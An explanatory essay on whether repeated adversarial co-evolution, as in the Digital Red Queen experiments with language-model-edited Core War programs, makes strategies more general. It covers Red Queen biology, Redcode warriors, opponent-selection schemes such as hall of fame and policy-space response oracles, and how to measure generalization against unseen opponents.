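# Repeated adversarial co-evolution: whether it makes strategies more general, and what the spread of behaviour shows

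## What is being asked, and the game in which it was tested

Adversarial co-evolution is a form of evolutionary search in which a strategy's score depends on other evolving strategies rather than on a fixed target. In the version discussed here, the search runs in rounds. In each round, it looks for a strategy that beats those found earlier, then adds the best one it finds (the round's champion) to the pool of opponents for later rounds. Similar methods, called self-play, produced strong programs for backgammon, Go and StarCraft II.

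Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, ran such a loop in the programming game Core War and made two claims. The generality claim is that later champions do better against opponents they never met during the search. Generality here means the share of a set of unseen opponents that a strategy beats, though these researchers also count ties. The convergence claim is that independent runs, each with a different starting program, drift toward one general-purpose way of playing. Sakana AI, the company that did the work with MIT, also published a plain-language summary titled *Digital Red Queen*, which compares this convergence to birds and bats evolving wings separately.

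The claim that strategies become more general doesn't imply that they become alike, or the reverse. The two can seem like one finding if we assume that improving strategies all approach a single best way to play. Suppose there are six test opponents and two runs, and each run's champion at first beats one opponent. Later, run A's champion beats opponents 1, 2 and 3, while run B's beats 4, 5 and 6. Each champion now beats three times as many opponents as before, but no opponent loses to both. If both runs instead settled on the same simple strategy, which beat only opponent 1, their champions would be identical but no more general than at the start. The two claims are less independent when strategies are very general, because two strategies that each beat 90% of the opponents must have at least 80% of the opponents in common among those they beat. Well below that level, each claim has to be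 measured separately.

### Fixed targets and moving ones

Evolution against a fixed target is hill climbing. Apart from luck, a given program always gets the same score. The search keeps variants that score higher, and progress stops when no variant within reach scores higher. If the target is a single opponent, evolution will probably produce a specialist, because the score doesn't distinguish a program that plays well from one that exploits a quirk of that opponent.

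When the opponents change, so does which strategies do well. A new strategy that must face many past champions at once can't rely on exploiting one quirk, because the champions have different weaknesses. Whatever works against all of them has some chance of working against unfamiliar opponents too, which is the reason to hope that co-evolution makes strategies more general. The past champions need to be varied, though, because ten near-copies of one program exert about the same pressure as one.

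Co-evolution may fail to produce general strategies because it can go in cycles. Suppose the game is rock-paper-scissors and each new champion has to beat only the previous one. Paper replaces rock, scissors replace paper, and rock replaces scissors, so after three hundred rounds the champion is rock again. Kumar and colleagues count a cycle whenever program a defeats b, b defeats c, and c defeats a. The obvious remedy is to keep the old champions as opponents, since no single move beats all of rock, paper and scissors. But for that to work, the game must contain a strategy that does better against all three together, and rock-paper-scissors doesn't. So whether co-evolution yields generalists depends partly on the game.

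Biologists met the same problem much earlier. In 1973 the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen argued from the fossil record that a species' chance of extinction does not depend on how long it has already existed. He proposed that rivals and enemies answer each adaptation with adaptations of their own, so a species must keep evolving just to hold its place. He named this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that staying put takes all the running she can do. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) summarises the idea as evolution that never stops while average relative fitness stays constant. When such a process runs on a computer, a champion's score against its contemporaries shows little about progress, because the contemporaries change too, so outside opponents are needed to measure it.

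Brockhurst and colleagues distinguish three modes of Red Queen evolution, with quite different implications for the two claims:

- In an escalation, both sides push a trait further in one direction. Camellias grow thicker fruit walls and the weevils that bore into them grow longer snouts, which looks like progress of a sort.
- In a fluctuation, rare types have the advantage until they become common, and the population goes round and round.
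- In a chase, one side evolves away from the other through a space of many traits, and the pursuer follows. Separate populations tend to move apart: the bills of crossbills and the pine cones they feed on differ from place to place.

Biology therefore gives no general reason to expect independent runs to converge, and the chase suggests that they would diverge. The mode of coevolution can also depend on the environment. The review describes how the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a virus that infects it escalate in nutrient-rich liquid but fluctuate in soil, where resistance reduces the bacterium's fitness more. Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013), in *Reining in the Red Queen*, doubt that such coevolution is common. In their evolutionary game with three species, all three adapted continuously in only a very small minority of possible outcomes.

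### How a Core War battle runs

A. K. Dewdney, a computer scientist at the University of Western Ontario, introduced Core War to the public in *Scientific American* in 1984. Players write programs, called warriors, in Redcode, a simplified assembly language in which each line is a single machine operation. Players cannot intervene once the battle starts.

Warriors fight in the core, a ring of memory cells that each hold one instruction. Kumar and colleagues used the common size of 8,000 cells. They limited warriors to 100 instructions and placed them at random, at least 100 cells apart. At each step, the simulator executes one instruction from each warrior in turn. A battle lasts at most 80,000 steps.

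Code and data occupy the same cells, so a warrior's instructions can overwrite anything in the core, including its own program or its opponent's. One instruction, DAT, ends any process (a running thread of a program) that executes it. A warrior attacks by writing a DAT into a cell that the opponent will later execute. Empty cells also hold DATs, so a process that runs past the end of its program into an empty cell ends too.

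Addresses are relative to the instruction that uses them, so 0 is its own cell, 1 is the next cell and -1 is the one before. The shortest classic warrior, Imp, is the single line `MOV 0, 1`, which copies the instruction in its own cell into the next cell. Execution then passes to that cell, which now holds the same instruction, and Imp moves round the ring indefinitely. Karonen's beginners' guide explains that Imp seldom wins because an opponent it overwrites starts executing `MOV 0, 1` too and becomes a second Imp, so the battle ends in a tie. A measure that groups ties with wins counts every such battle in Imp's favour.

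Dwarf, at four lines, can kill:

```
ADD #4, 3
MOV 2, @2
JMP -2
DAT #0, #0
```

Execution starts at the top. The ADD adds the number 4 to the second field of the instruction three cells ahead, so the last line becomes `DAT #0, #4`. This line serves as both counter and ammunition. The MOV copies it, and the @ sign tells the simulator to use the counter to find the destination: four cells beyond the DAT itself. The JMP sends execution back two cells, to the ADD. After a second pass the memory looks like this, with dots for stretches of empty core:

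```
ADD #4, 3
MOV 2, @2
JMP -2
DAT #0, #8      counter, now at 8
...
DAT #0, #4      first bomb, 4 cells on
...
DAT #0, #8      second bomb, 8 cells on
```

Each bomb takes three instructions, and a full lap takes 2,000 bombs, or 6,000 steps. On the last pass of the lap, the counter returns to zero and Dwarf copies the DAT onto itself, which does no harm. Dwarf escapes its own bombs only because the core size, 8,000, is divisible by 4. Any opponent that stays in four neighbouring cells is hit on every lap, although a hit on a cell it never executes may do no harm.

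The 1984 game gave each side one process. Dewdney's follow-up column, *A Core War bestiary of viruses, worms and other threats*, added the instruction SPL, which splits execution in two, so that one process continues at the next cell and another starts at an address the programmer chooses. According to Corewar Docs' *Warriors*, a warrior leaves the battle only when all its processes have ended, so having several makes it harder to eliminate. But each process runs more slowly, because the warrior still gets only one instruction per step. With 200 processes, each one runs on every 200th step.

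Scoring rewards both survival and killing. In a battle with N warriors, Kumar and colleagues spread N points evenly over the 80,000 steps, and the warriors still alive at each step split that step's points. If two warriors fight and one dies after 20,000 steps, each has collected 0.25 points by then. The survivor collects the remaining 1.5 and finishes with 1.75. If both last to the end, each gets 1. The researchers average the scores over 20 battles with new random placements, and the warrior with the higher average in a one-on-one match defeats the other.

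### Bombers, replicators and scanners

Dwarf is a bomber, a type of program that scatters DAT instructions without knowing where the opponent is. Replicators copy themselves around the core and start new processes in the copies. Scanners search for the opponent, then concentrate their attack on what they find. Players call the three types rock (or stone), paper and scissors, respectively, and Corewar Docs' *Strategies* explains the mechanics behind the nicknames.

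Replicators tend to beat bombers. A bomb that kills one copy leaves the others running, and they run faster because fewer processes now share the warrior's turns. Eventually the replicator copies itself over the bomber. Scanners tend to beat replicators. When a scanner finds a copy, it bombards the area with SPL instructions instead of DATs. The replicator's processes execute these and multiply uselessly, so its working copies run very slowly, and the scanner then overwrites the core with DATs. The same scanner struggles against a bomber. A simple scanner looks for cells with non-zero numbers, and Dwarf's bombs contain its counter, so the core fills with false alarms. Scanners are also long programs, which makes them easier to hit.

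These matchups complete a cycle, but they are only tendencies between types, and particular warriors are exceptions. The players' manual *My First Corewar Book* says only that bombers beat scanners "more often", and describes the bombers' helplessness against replicators as a problem players eventually got around. Many warriors also combine types. In *Paper*, the player wangsawm estimates that a hybrid performs at about the average of the types it combines. If that always held, Core War would be close to rock-paper-scissors. Mixing strategies would only make a warrior's results more even, and a search would have no strong generalist to find. But this is one player's rule of thumb, with no tallies to support it. Whether any warrior can beat that average is an empirical question, which makes Core War a fair place to test the generality claim. The game can clearly produce cycles, and nobody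 designed a winning generalist into it.

### Code and behaviour

The convergence claim requires a way to judge whether two warriors are alike. They can be compared in at least two ways, by genotype or by phenotype. A warrior's genotype is its source code, or a numerical summary of it. Its phenotype is what the program does, here its list of scores against a fixed set of test opponents.

Dwarf shows that similar genotypes do not always go with similar phenotypes. Karonen remarks that its fourth line can be left out, because the empty cell in that position already holds a DAT with zeros in it. The three-line and four-line versions therefore have different genotypes but the same phenotype. Changing one character of the original, so that the first line adds 3 instead of 4, has a much larger effect. Since 3 does not divide 8,000, the bombs land on different cells on each pass through memory, until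 one hits Dwarf's own MOV and the program kills itself on its 8,000th turn. This version is almost identical to the original in text but gets different results against any opponent that can outlast 8,000 steps.

Kumar and colleagues define a warrior's phenotype as the vector of its scores in one-on-one battles against 317 human-written warriors. For the genotype, they use a text embedding of the warrior's source code, a list of numbers from a language model that assigns similar lists to similar texts. Because the phenotype records only results, not tactics, a bomber and a replicator that won and lost the same battles by the same margins would count as behaving identically. "Behaviour" in the convergence claim therefore has a narrower meaning than a spectator would give it.

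Evolutionary search produces new genotypes with a mutation operator, a procedure that turns an existing program into a variant. The traditional operator makes random changes to instructions and numbers, but in Redcode most random changes break the program. Kumar and colleagues instead use a large language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. They give it a short manual of the language with a few example warriors, then an existing program and an instruction to modify it in ways that could improve its performance. The model can also write a warrior from scratch. It is not given the battle results, so its edits rely on the prompt and on its training, which included a great deal of code. The search then keeps or discards the resulting programs according to their scores in the simulator.

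## Choosing the opponents for each round

Because the search keeps or discards warriors by their scores, the choice of opponents largely settles what it will favour. Kumar and colleagues made each new warrior face every earlier champion. They call their algorithm Digital Red Queen and describe it as a deliberately minimal version of earlier self-play methods. It has three steps:

1. Start with one warrior, w₀, written by a person or by a language model.
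2. In round t, search for a warrior that scores as highly as possible against all the earlier ones, w₀ to wₜ₋₁.
3. Add the best warrior found, wₜ, to the pool, leave the older ones unchanged, and begin the next round.

In symbols, each round looks for

```
w_t = the w that maximises E[ Fitness(w; {w_0, ..., w_(t-1)}) ]
```

where E is the average over battles with different random placements. Because the old champions stay frozen, each round taken alone is a search against a fixed target, and the target moves only between rounds.

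Written as a formula, the score of warrior i in one battle, which the researchers call its fitness, is

```
Fitness(i) = sum over all T steps of (N / T) × (a_i / A)
```

N is the number of warriors and T is 80,000. At each step, a_i is 1 if warrior i is alive and 0 if dead, and A is the number of warriors alive. In the earlier example, where one side of a duel dies at step 20,000, the survivor scores 1.75 and the loser 0.25.

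During the search, though, battles usually have more than two sides. The old champions share one core with the candidate and also attack each other. Suppose a candidate fights two champions, and one of them kills the other at step 20,000. If the remaining two warriors survive to the end, each scores 0.25 + 60,000 × (3/80,000) × ½ = 1.375. The candidate beats the par score of 1 without harming another warrior. A warrior that only avoids being killed can therefore score well in these battles, but the generality test consists of duels, where no third warrior can kill the opponent for it.

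### The search inside a round

Each round uses MAP-Elites, a search method that Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015. It sorts programs into a grid according to what they do and keeps only the best program in each cell. Kumar and colleagues gave the grid two axes, both on logarithmic scales, for how many processes a program creates with SPL instructions and how many different memory addresses it touches. The algorithm repeatedly picks a program at random from the grid, and the language model edits it. The simulator then runs the new version against the round's opponents to determine its score and its position on the grid. The new version takes the cell at that position if the cell is empty or if the new version outscores the program already there.

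For example, neither Imp nor Dwarf starts any extra processes. But Imp eventually touches all 8,000 cells and Dwarf only about 2,000, so they never compete for the same place if the grid is fine enough.

This helps when a program has to pass through weak versions before it becomes strong. A half-working replicator may lose nearly every battle but stay in its cell because no better program behaves the same way. A later edit may then complete it, whereas a search that kept only the highest scorer would already have discarded it.

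To test whether the grid mattered, the researchers merged all its cells into one, so that every new program had to beat the single best one so far. Scores within each round fell significantly, especially in later rounds. This is good evidence that the grid helps programs beat their training opponents. The comparison measured only scores within rounds, so it doesn't show whether the grid also makes champions more general.

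Scores averaged over 1,920 grids also give a rough picture of what wins. The best warriors started many processes and touched little memory. Among warriors with few processes, those that spread over more memory did better. Kumar and colleagues admit that averaging scores earned against different opponents isn't strictly justified, so these patterns are only a hint about good play.

### Cycling, forgetting and disengagement

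A strategy's score and its rank among its rivals can both change drastically when its opponents change. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) attributes several failures of co-evolution to this, including cycling and forgetting. Both can be seen in a table of results for every champion against every other. The table below covers the first five champions of a rock-paper-scissors run in which each champion has to beat only its predecessor. Each entry gives the result for the champion in that row.

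| | 0: Rock | 1: Paper | 2: Scissors | 3: Rock | 4: Paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Rock | – | loss | win | tie | loss |
| 1: Paper | win | – | loss | win | tie |
| 2: Scissors | loss | win | – | loss | win |
| 3: Rock | tie | loss | win | – | loss |
| 4: Paper | win | tie | loss | win | – |

Each entry just to the left of the diagonal is a win, so anyone who checks only the newest match sees unbroken progress. But every entry one place further left is a loss, and this repeating striped pattern indicates a cycle.

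Forgetting can be seen by reading down a column of the table. *A Game-Theoretic Memory Mechanism for Coevolution* (Ficici and Pollack, 2003) defines it as the loss of a trait that the search later turns out to need. In the column for champion 0, paper wins and then scissors loses, so the ability to beat rock has been lost. Every cycle involves forgetting, but forgetting can also happen without a cycle. If champions 1 to 5 all beat champion 0 and champions 6 to 10 all lose to it, the later champions lack an ability the earlier ones had, even if no three champions in the table form a cycle.

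Disengagement happens when one side becomes so much better than the other that scores stop distinguishing good candidates from bad ones. Cartlidge and Bullock (2003) demonstrated it in *Caring versus Sharing* with two populations of 25 binary strings, each string 100 digits long. In a contest, the string with more ones won. Mutation was biased towards ones in one population, the "parasites", and unbiased in the other, the "hosts". In a typical run, the parasites improved until every parasite beat every host it met. All parasites then had the same score, and so did all hosts, so selection could not favour better strings in either population. The number of ones in both populations fell toward what mutation alone would produce, about 75 per string for the parasites and 50 for the hosts. In the run they show, the longest period of disengagement lasted from about generation 250 to generation 500.

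The remedy was to stop giving the highest fitness to the parasites that won most often. A parasite's fitness became 2x/λ − x²/λ², where x is its win rate divided by the best parasite's. With λ set to 0.75, a parasite that wins three quarters as often as the best one gets the maximum fitness of 1, while the best one gets 0.89. Hosts then sometimes won, so their scores differed again, and the two populations stayed engaged throughout the run shown.

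Disengagement appears in a win table as a block of identical rows, provided the rows include ordinary candidates from within a round. A table of champions alone can mislead, because real progress also produces a solid triangle of wins over all earlier champions.

Digital Red Queen has some protection here. Its opponents are frozen, so they can't improve during a round. Its scoring also distinguishes between losing warriors. If everyone else is still alive, a warrior that dies at step 20,000 gets 0.25 and one that dies at step 5,000 gets about 0.06. A new program can also enter an empty cell of the grid whatever its score.

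### From the latest champion to the whole history

Testing new strategies against only the latest champion takes the least computation, and it focuses the search on beating what is often the strongest opponent so far. However, it carries a high risk of cycling and over-specialisation. In *Surprising strategies obtained by stochastic optimization in partially observable games*, Cauwet and Teytaud (2018) warn that strategies produced this way can beat the previous generation and still be unable to compete with simple tools.

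Cauwet and Teytaud also tried a much stricter rule, under which a new strategy enters the pool only if it beats every strategy already there. In rock-paper-scissors, this rule halts the search almost at once, because nothing beats both rock and paper once they are in the pool. A looser version compares the new strategy with one earlier strategy drawn at random. Across 12 games, including Battleship and several card games, these two methods often did well, but their results varied from game to game. Another method worked when nothing else did. It generated a large number of random strategies, played them all against each other once, and kept the one with the best average, without any further rounds. Cauwet and Teytaud ran each method only once per game, so their ranking of the methods is weak evidence, but their results suggest that a broad set of opponents can sometimes be enough to find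 a good strategy without co-evolution.

Kumar and colleagues varied the history length, K, which is the number of most recent champions that a new warrior has to face. A short history limits the computation needed for each battle and guards against forgetting recent opponents, but it may not break a cycle. For example, suppose K = 2 in rock-paper-scissors and each new champion is the move with the best total score against the previous two. After rock and paper, the best choice is paper, which beats one and ties with the other. The next champion faces paper twice, so scissors wins. The sequence runs rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, rock, rock, and so on, which is the same cycle at half speed.

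Keeping the whole history slows the cycle further. If the search stays with a move until another scores strictly higher against that history, paper lasts 3 rounds, scissors 6, rock 9, and then paper again for 12. Individual champions don't get any better, but the pool does in one sense, because its mix of moves slowly approaches equal thirds, which no opponent can beat on average.

When Kumar and colleagues raised K from 1 to 10 in Core War, the total number of three-way cycles across all runs fell by 77%. Some decline would occur even in rock-paper-scissors, because a longer history slows the rotation through the three moves. Counting the starting move and 20 rounds, facing the whole history instead of only the latest champion cuts the number of three-way cycles from 343 to 300, or about 13%. The far larger drop in Core War suggests that warriors evolved against long histories hold up better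 against several kinds of opponent at once.

Other factors may also contribute to the 77%, though. A tie can't form part of a ring, so the count would also fall if champions with long histories more often survive to the end against each other. Noise also creates rings, since three evenly matched programs whose results are coin tosses will form one a quarter of the time.

The comparison is also narrow, because every round's grid starts with all the earlier champions in it, even when K is 1. The search with K = 1 therefore keeps its old programs and loses only its old opponents, so the 77% measures only the effect of keeping old opponents. Keeping the old programs without the old opponents might even encourage cycling, because if the champion from two rounds ago beats the latest one, it is already in the grid with a winning score.

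A long history has a price: each new champion matters less. Suppose a candidate's score is its average over separate duels, each worth between 0 and 2 points. Going from n opponents to n + 1 gives

```
new average = (n × old average + score against the newcomer) / (n + 1)
```

The newcomer can thus shift the average by at most 2/(n + 1). The second opponent can shift it by a full point, the tenth by 0.2 and the twentieth by 0.1. Digital Red Queen puts everyone in one battle, so this formula isn't exact there, and a single very aggressive warrior could still disrupt the whole battle. But Kumar and colleagues expect the same trend, with the fitness function changing less and less each round. For this reason alone, we should expect champions to change more slowly in later rounds, even if no warrior has found a lasting best strategy.

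The newest champion's share of the opponents may have stopped shrinking partway through the experiment. The researchers call K = 10 the full algorithm, but they averaged 1,920 grids from 96 runs, or 20 per run, which suggests that each run lasted 20 rounds. If so, the oldest champions began to drop out at round 11, and the newest champion made up one in ten opponents from then on.

### Sampling and weighting the past

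A growing pool makes each evaluation take more computation, and putting many programs in one core makes a different game from a duel. The hall of fame that Rosin and Belew described in 1997 avoids both problems. It stores the best strategy of every generation but tests each candidate against only a random sample of them, so the computation per evaluation stays constant as the archive grows. Dilution remains, because the newest champion appears in only one sample in a hundred when 10 opponents are drawn from 1,000. A hall of fame also does little about disengagement. If the current candidates all beat every old champion, adding more old champions won't show which candidates are better.

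Fictitious play, which George W. Brown proposed in 1951, has each player respond to the average of the opponent's past play, giving every past strategy the same weight. Digital Red Queen would come very close to this if it scored candidates in separate duels and averaged the results.

Weighting all past opponents equally works badly when many of them are similar. Suppose the pool holds eight near-copies of rock, one paper and one scissors. The best reply to this mix is paper, which beats the eight rocks, ties with paper and loses to scissors. So the search produces another paper, even though the pool already has one.

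Policy-space response oracles deal with this by working out the weights from the results. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the method, which repeats three operations:

- Play all the stored strategies against each other and enter the average results in a payoff table.
- Compute from the table how often to meet each strategy.
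- Train a new strategy against opponents drawn at those rates, then add it to the table.

The weights can come from a Nash equilibrium, a mixture for each player such that neither can gain by changing theirs alone. In the example with eight rocks, the rocks share one third of the weight, and paper and scissors get one third each, so the duplicates no longer count extra. Rock, paper and scissors all average zero against this mixture, so the search can find a higher score only with a strategy that isn't in the table yet.

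For two players whose gains and losses cancel out, linear programming finds this equilibrium quickly. Core War duels nearly fit this description, since two warriors split a fixed 2 points. Updating the table need not take much computation, because an eleventh champion adds only ten new match-ups. Kumar and colleagues still skipped the table and put all the old champions straight into the battle. The method also works with language models. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026) uses it to co-evolve problem-solving rules that a model writes.

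Lanctot and colleagues also use the framework to write each of the simpler choices as a list of weights on past strategies. With the shortest memory, the latest strategy gets all the weight, and in fictitious play each of K past strategies gets 1/K. *Self-adaptive PSRO* (2024) lists equal weights and the Nash equilibrium among several rules that can be used in the second step. Researchers can therefore change the choice of opponents by changing the weights, without changing the rest of the search. Other schemes pick opponents by running a tournament, as Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026) do in *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, or give extra weight to the hardest opponent.

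Equilibrium weights can limit generality because they give zero weight to many stored strategies that a perfect player would never use. A search that never plays against these strategies may not learn to beat them, and unfamiliar opponents often have similar flaws. Lanctot and colleagues therefore give each of K + 1 strategies a weight of at least γ/(K + 1), where the experimenter sets γ. With ten past strategies plus the one in training and γ = 0.4, each strategy gets a weight of at least 3.6%.

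They tested this on Leduc poker, a small game with six cards. Players trained with a high γ of 0.4 were the hardest to exploit, meaning that an opponent trained specifically against them gained least. Players trained with a γ of 0.1 won the most from a fixed opponent. The researchers also compared their methods with a neural-network version of fictitious play, which ended up harder to exploit, though policy-space response oracles won more against a set of fixed opponents. They attribute part of fictitious play's advantage to how it averages past play at each decision within a hand, so the difference isn't due only to the choice of opponents. The results still show that the best choice depends on the aim, since a player that is hard to exploit and one that beats many others may come from different mixtures.

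Ficici and Pollack instead used the equilibrium as a memory. Their "Nash memory" stores useful past strategies as a mixture that never gets worse as the search goes on, which prevents forgetting as long as the memory has room. Oliehoek, de Jong and Vlassis (2006) point out in *The Parallel Nash Memory for Asymmetric Games* that this guarantee holds only for symmetric games, and they extend the idea to asymmetric ones. Core War is symmetric, so the original version would apply. However, the guarantee covers the quality of the mixture as a whole, and any single program in it may still be a specialist.

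Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025), in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, compared a plain hall of fame with three alternatives for evolving simulated predator and prey robots. Each method had 10 runs of 75 billion simulation steps. The first alternative capped the archive at 25,000 robots and removed those that another archived robot matched or outdid against opponents from every period. The second let ten separate populations fill one shared archive, which made the opponents more varied. The third, called Generalist, kept no archive. It trained robots against 10 opponents at a time and then tested them against all 80 in the current population, so that a robot replaced an older one only if its gains held up against the larger group.

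The champions of all four methods then played against each other. A predator's score is the share of the time limit left when it catches the prey, and the prey's score is the share that has passed.

| Method | Predators | Prey |
|---|---|---|
| Plain hall of fame | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Capped archive | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Shared archive, ten populations | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Generalist | 0.57 | 0.72 |

The plain hall of fame came last, though it did not differ significantly from the capped archive in statistical tests. All four methods made progress in the long run, but when Nolfi and Pagliuca compared robots from different periods against each other, only Generalist improved in every period. The three archive methods sometimes got worse, even though they had thousands of old opponents to draw on.

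The methods also differed in their number of parents, which may explain part of the gap. The plain hall of fame evolved one parent on each side, while Generalist kept 80. The shared archive's lead over the plain one fits the idea that ten near-copies of an opponent add little pressure. Generalist's lead suggests that it also helps to discard gains that vanish against opponents outside the training set. Digital Red Queen doesn't check for such gains, because it chooses each champion solely by its score against the opponents it trained on.

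## Testing strategies against opponents they have never met

A rising training score doesn't show that a champion has become more general, because the opponents change from round to round. In Digital Red Queen, a score of 1.4 in round 5 and 1.2 in round 15 come from tests against different opponents, so the two scores don't show which champion is stronger.

### Ancestors as opponents

Cliff and Miller proposed a partial remedy in 1995. After a run ends, the experimenter plays the champion of each generation against the other side's champions from all earlier generations, and marks each win on a triangular chart. Miconi and Channon describe this test and two later variants in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*. In one, each champion also plays champions from later generations. In the other, a new champion joins a list of record-holders only if it beats everyone already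 on it.

A triangle full of wins rules out cycling and forgetting within that run. It doesn't show much more than that, because, as Miconi (2009), in *Why Coevolution Doesn't "Work"*, points out, people use the word "progress" for three different things:

- Local progress means doing better against current opponents.
- Historical progress means doing better against previous opponents.
- Global progress means doing better against the whole space of possible opponents.

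Tests against ancestors measure historical progress. Miconi considers it a common error to treat the results as global progress, because this uses the training set as a test set. This is literally true in Digital Red Queen when the search uses the full history. The champion of round 10 was selected for scoring well against champions 0 to 9, so beating them again adds little information. The test is more informative when K is 1, because the search then used only champion 9 as an opponent.

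In practice, greater historical progress does not always mean greater global progress. Miconi and Channon recount an experiment in which Nolfi and Floreano evolved predator and prey robots with and without a hall of fame. The robots evolved with a hall of fame were better at beating their own ancestors, but in some circumstances they lost to robots evolved without one.

Miconi and Channon found the same gap among simulated creatures made of jointed blocks, which compete to be closest to a cube when time runs out. Each run had two populations and lasted 500 generations. They took every tenth champion from each population in two runs, which gave four lists of 50, and played each champion against the 150 on the other three lists. In one population, the champions from around generations 110, 280 to 300, 340 and 360 had all beaten every opponent from their own run. Those from generations 340 and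 360 also beat nearly all of the 150, but the others did much worse. One population that had champions with perfect records against opponents from their own run scored well below another population that had none. Two runs are too few to show how common this is, but they do show that beating every opponent from the same run doesn't guarantee success against opponents from another.

Simione and Nolfi (2019) wrote that no competitive co-evolution experiment had yet shown long-term global progress, and that the most common outcome was cycling. The robots that Nolfi and Pagliuca later evolved did make long-term progress, so such progress is possible but not safe to assume.

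### A definition that includes the opponents

"All possible opponents" is too vague to test against, and most possible opponents are useless. Chong, Tiño and Yao (2008), in *Measuring Generalization Performance in Co-evolutionary Learning*, replaced it with a stated distribution of opponents. They define a strategy's generalization performance as its expected result against an opponent drawn from that distribution:

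```
G(i) = E[ g(i, j) ],   with opponent j drawn from P
```

Here g(i, j) is the result of strategy i against opponent j, and P gives the probability of drawing each opponent. If g is 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, G is the share of opponents that i beats, which is generality as defined earlier. Generality therefore depends on the distribution of opponents, so the same warrior can have a generality of 0.8 against randomly generated programs and 0.3 against tournament winners.

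Chong and colleagues used a 150-round iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 4 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. A strategy consists of a first move and a reply to each of the four possible combinations of the players' previous moves, so there are 2⁵ = 32 strategies, few enough to test a strategy against all of them. With three levels of cooperation instead of two there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 strategies. With four levels there are 4¹⁷, or about 17 billion, so from four levels up an experimenter has to test against a sample.

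### How many opponents are enough

Suppose we draw N opponents independently from P and average the results. Let D be the error, meaning this average minus the true value G. Let d₁ be the result against the first opponent minus G, and so on. Then

```
D = (1/N) × (d_1 + d_2 + ... + d_N)
```

Each d is zero on average. D² is the sum of N² products of two d's, divided by N². The products that pair two different opponents average zero, because the draws are independent. The other N products are squares, and each averages σ², the variance of the strategy's results across opponents. So D² averages Nσ²/N², or σ²/N.

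Chebyshev's inequality turns this into a statement about large errors. If D is at least ε in size with probability p, those cases alone add at least pε² to the average of D². So pε² can't exceed σ²/N. When results lie between 0 and 1, σ² is at most 1/4, which happens when half the results are 0 and half are 1. Therefore

```
probability of an error of ε or more  ≤  1 / (4 × N × ε²)
```

The error is below 0.05 with 95% confidence if 1/(4 × N × 0.0025) is at most 0.05, where N is the number of random opponents, so 2,000 opponents are always enough. The formula doesn't include the size of the strategy space, so this holds for 17 billion strategies as well as for 59,049.

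Far fewer opponents are usually enough, because the inequality holds for any distribution of errors. Averages of many independent results tend to follow a bell curve, and when they do, about 385 opponents give the same precision. In the prisoner's dilemma with four levels, Chong and colleagues compared estimates from 500 opponents with estimates from 100,000. The win scores differed by an average of 1.5 points on a scale of 100, whereas the inequality guarantees only that the error is below 10 points with 95% confidence.

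For 317 opponents, the number of human-written warriors that Kumar and colleagues used, the ordinary standard error at a win rate of 50% is

```
√(0.5 × 0.5 / 317) = 0.028
```

This gives a 95% margin of about 0.055 either way. Chebyshev's inequality gives 0.126.

Neither margin applies to those 317 warriors, because nobody drew them at random from a known distribution. People wrote them, often building on each other's code, and other people decided which ones to keep. If the collection consisted of about 32 families of ten near-copies each, a champion would tend to win or lose against a whole family at once. The standard error would then be close to 0.09, as it is for 32 independent opponents. If the collection contains too many bombers, adding more warriors in the same proportions only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong average.

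We could instead treat the 317 warriors as the whole population of interest. A champion's share of wins would then have no sampling error except the luck of individual battles. But the result would apply only to those 317 warriors, and extending it to others would be a matter of judgement. The collection is still useful for comparing early and late champions, since both face the same opponents.

### Wins, ties and payoffs

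The choice of what to count can matter as much as the choice of opponents. Working through the 32 simplest prisoner's dilemma strategies by hand gives these results for two of them, each played against all 32:

| Strategy | Wins | Wins or ties | Average payoff per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0% | 25% | about 2 |
| Always defect | 75% | 100% | about 3 |

If ties count as wins, a player who always defects looks perfect, because it can't finish behind anyone. But two such players get only 1 point each per move when they meet, while two cooperators would get 4 each. Counting ties as wins favours Imp in the same way. Chong and colleagues counted a tie as a loss.

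They then ran co-evolution 30 times, with 20 strategies evolving for 300 generations, and selected strategies by total payoff. In the game with 32 strategies, the best strategy's win score fell from 52 to 19 out of 100. Part of this fall comes from the choice of measure, since strategies were not selected for winning individual games. But the average payoff against all 32 strategies, which is much closer to what they were selected for, also fell, from 3.06 to 2.81. So co-evolution made strategies less general, even though each run was long enough to try every strategy in the game.

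Chong and colleagues attribute the lower win score to naive cooperators. Once everyone in the population cooperates, all the strategies earn the same, so selection no longer favours those that would punish a defector over those that would tolerate one. The population then drifts, and in this game one strategy in eight always cooperates. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because such strategies made up only about 12% of the final populations. Counting wins also penalises sensible cooperators. Tit-for-tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, can never finish ahead of anyone. With three levels of cooperation, where only about 1% of strategies always cooperate fully, the win score fell from 60 to 52, a change within the margin of error.

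The final win score of 19 has a 95% margin of about 9 points, even though each strategy played all 32 possible opponents. All of that margin comes from differences between runs, so adding opponents can't reduce it. Showing that a method produces generalists therefore takes many independent runs as well as many opponents.

### Stronger test opponents

Random opponents may be a poor guide to how a strategy would do in a tournament, where most players are good. Chong and colleagues therefore built a test set of stronger strategies without relying on human experts. They generated a large pool of random strategies, played them all against each other, and kept the one with the highest total payoff. They did this 20 times to get 20 test opponents, starting from scratch each time so that the opponents would be less likely to all share one weakness. For the game with three levels, the largest pools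 had 10,000 strategies, more than the 6,000 or so that co-evolution could examine in a run. For the game with four levels, the pools had a million.

Evolved strategies won fewer games against the selected opponents than against random ones, and the gap tended to be greater with larger pools. In the game with four levels, strategies that had beaten most random opponents did badly against the selected ones. A high score against random opponents may therefore mean only that the strategy beats poor players.

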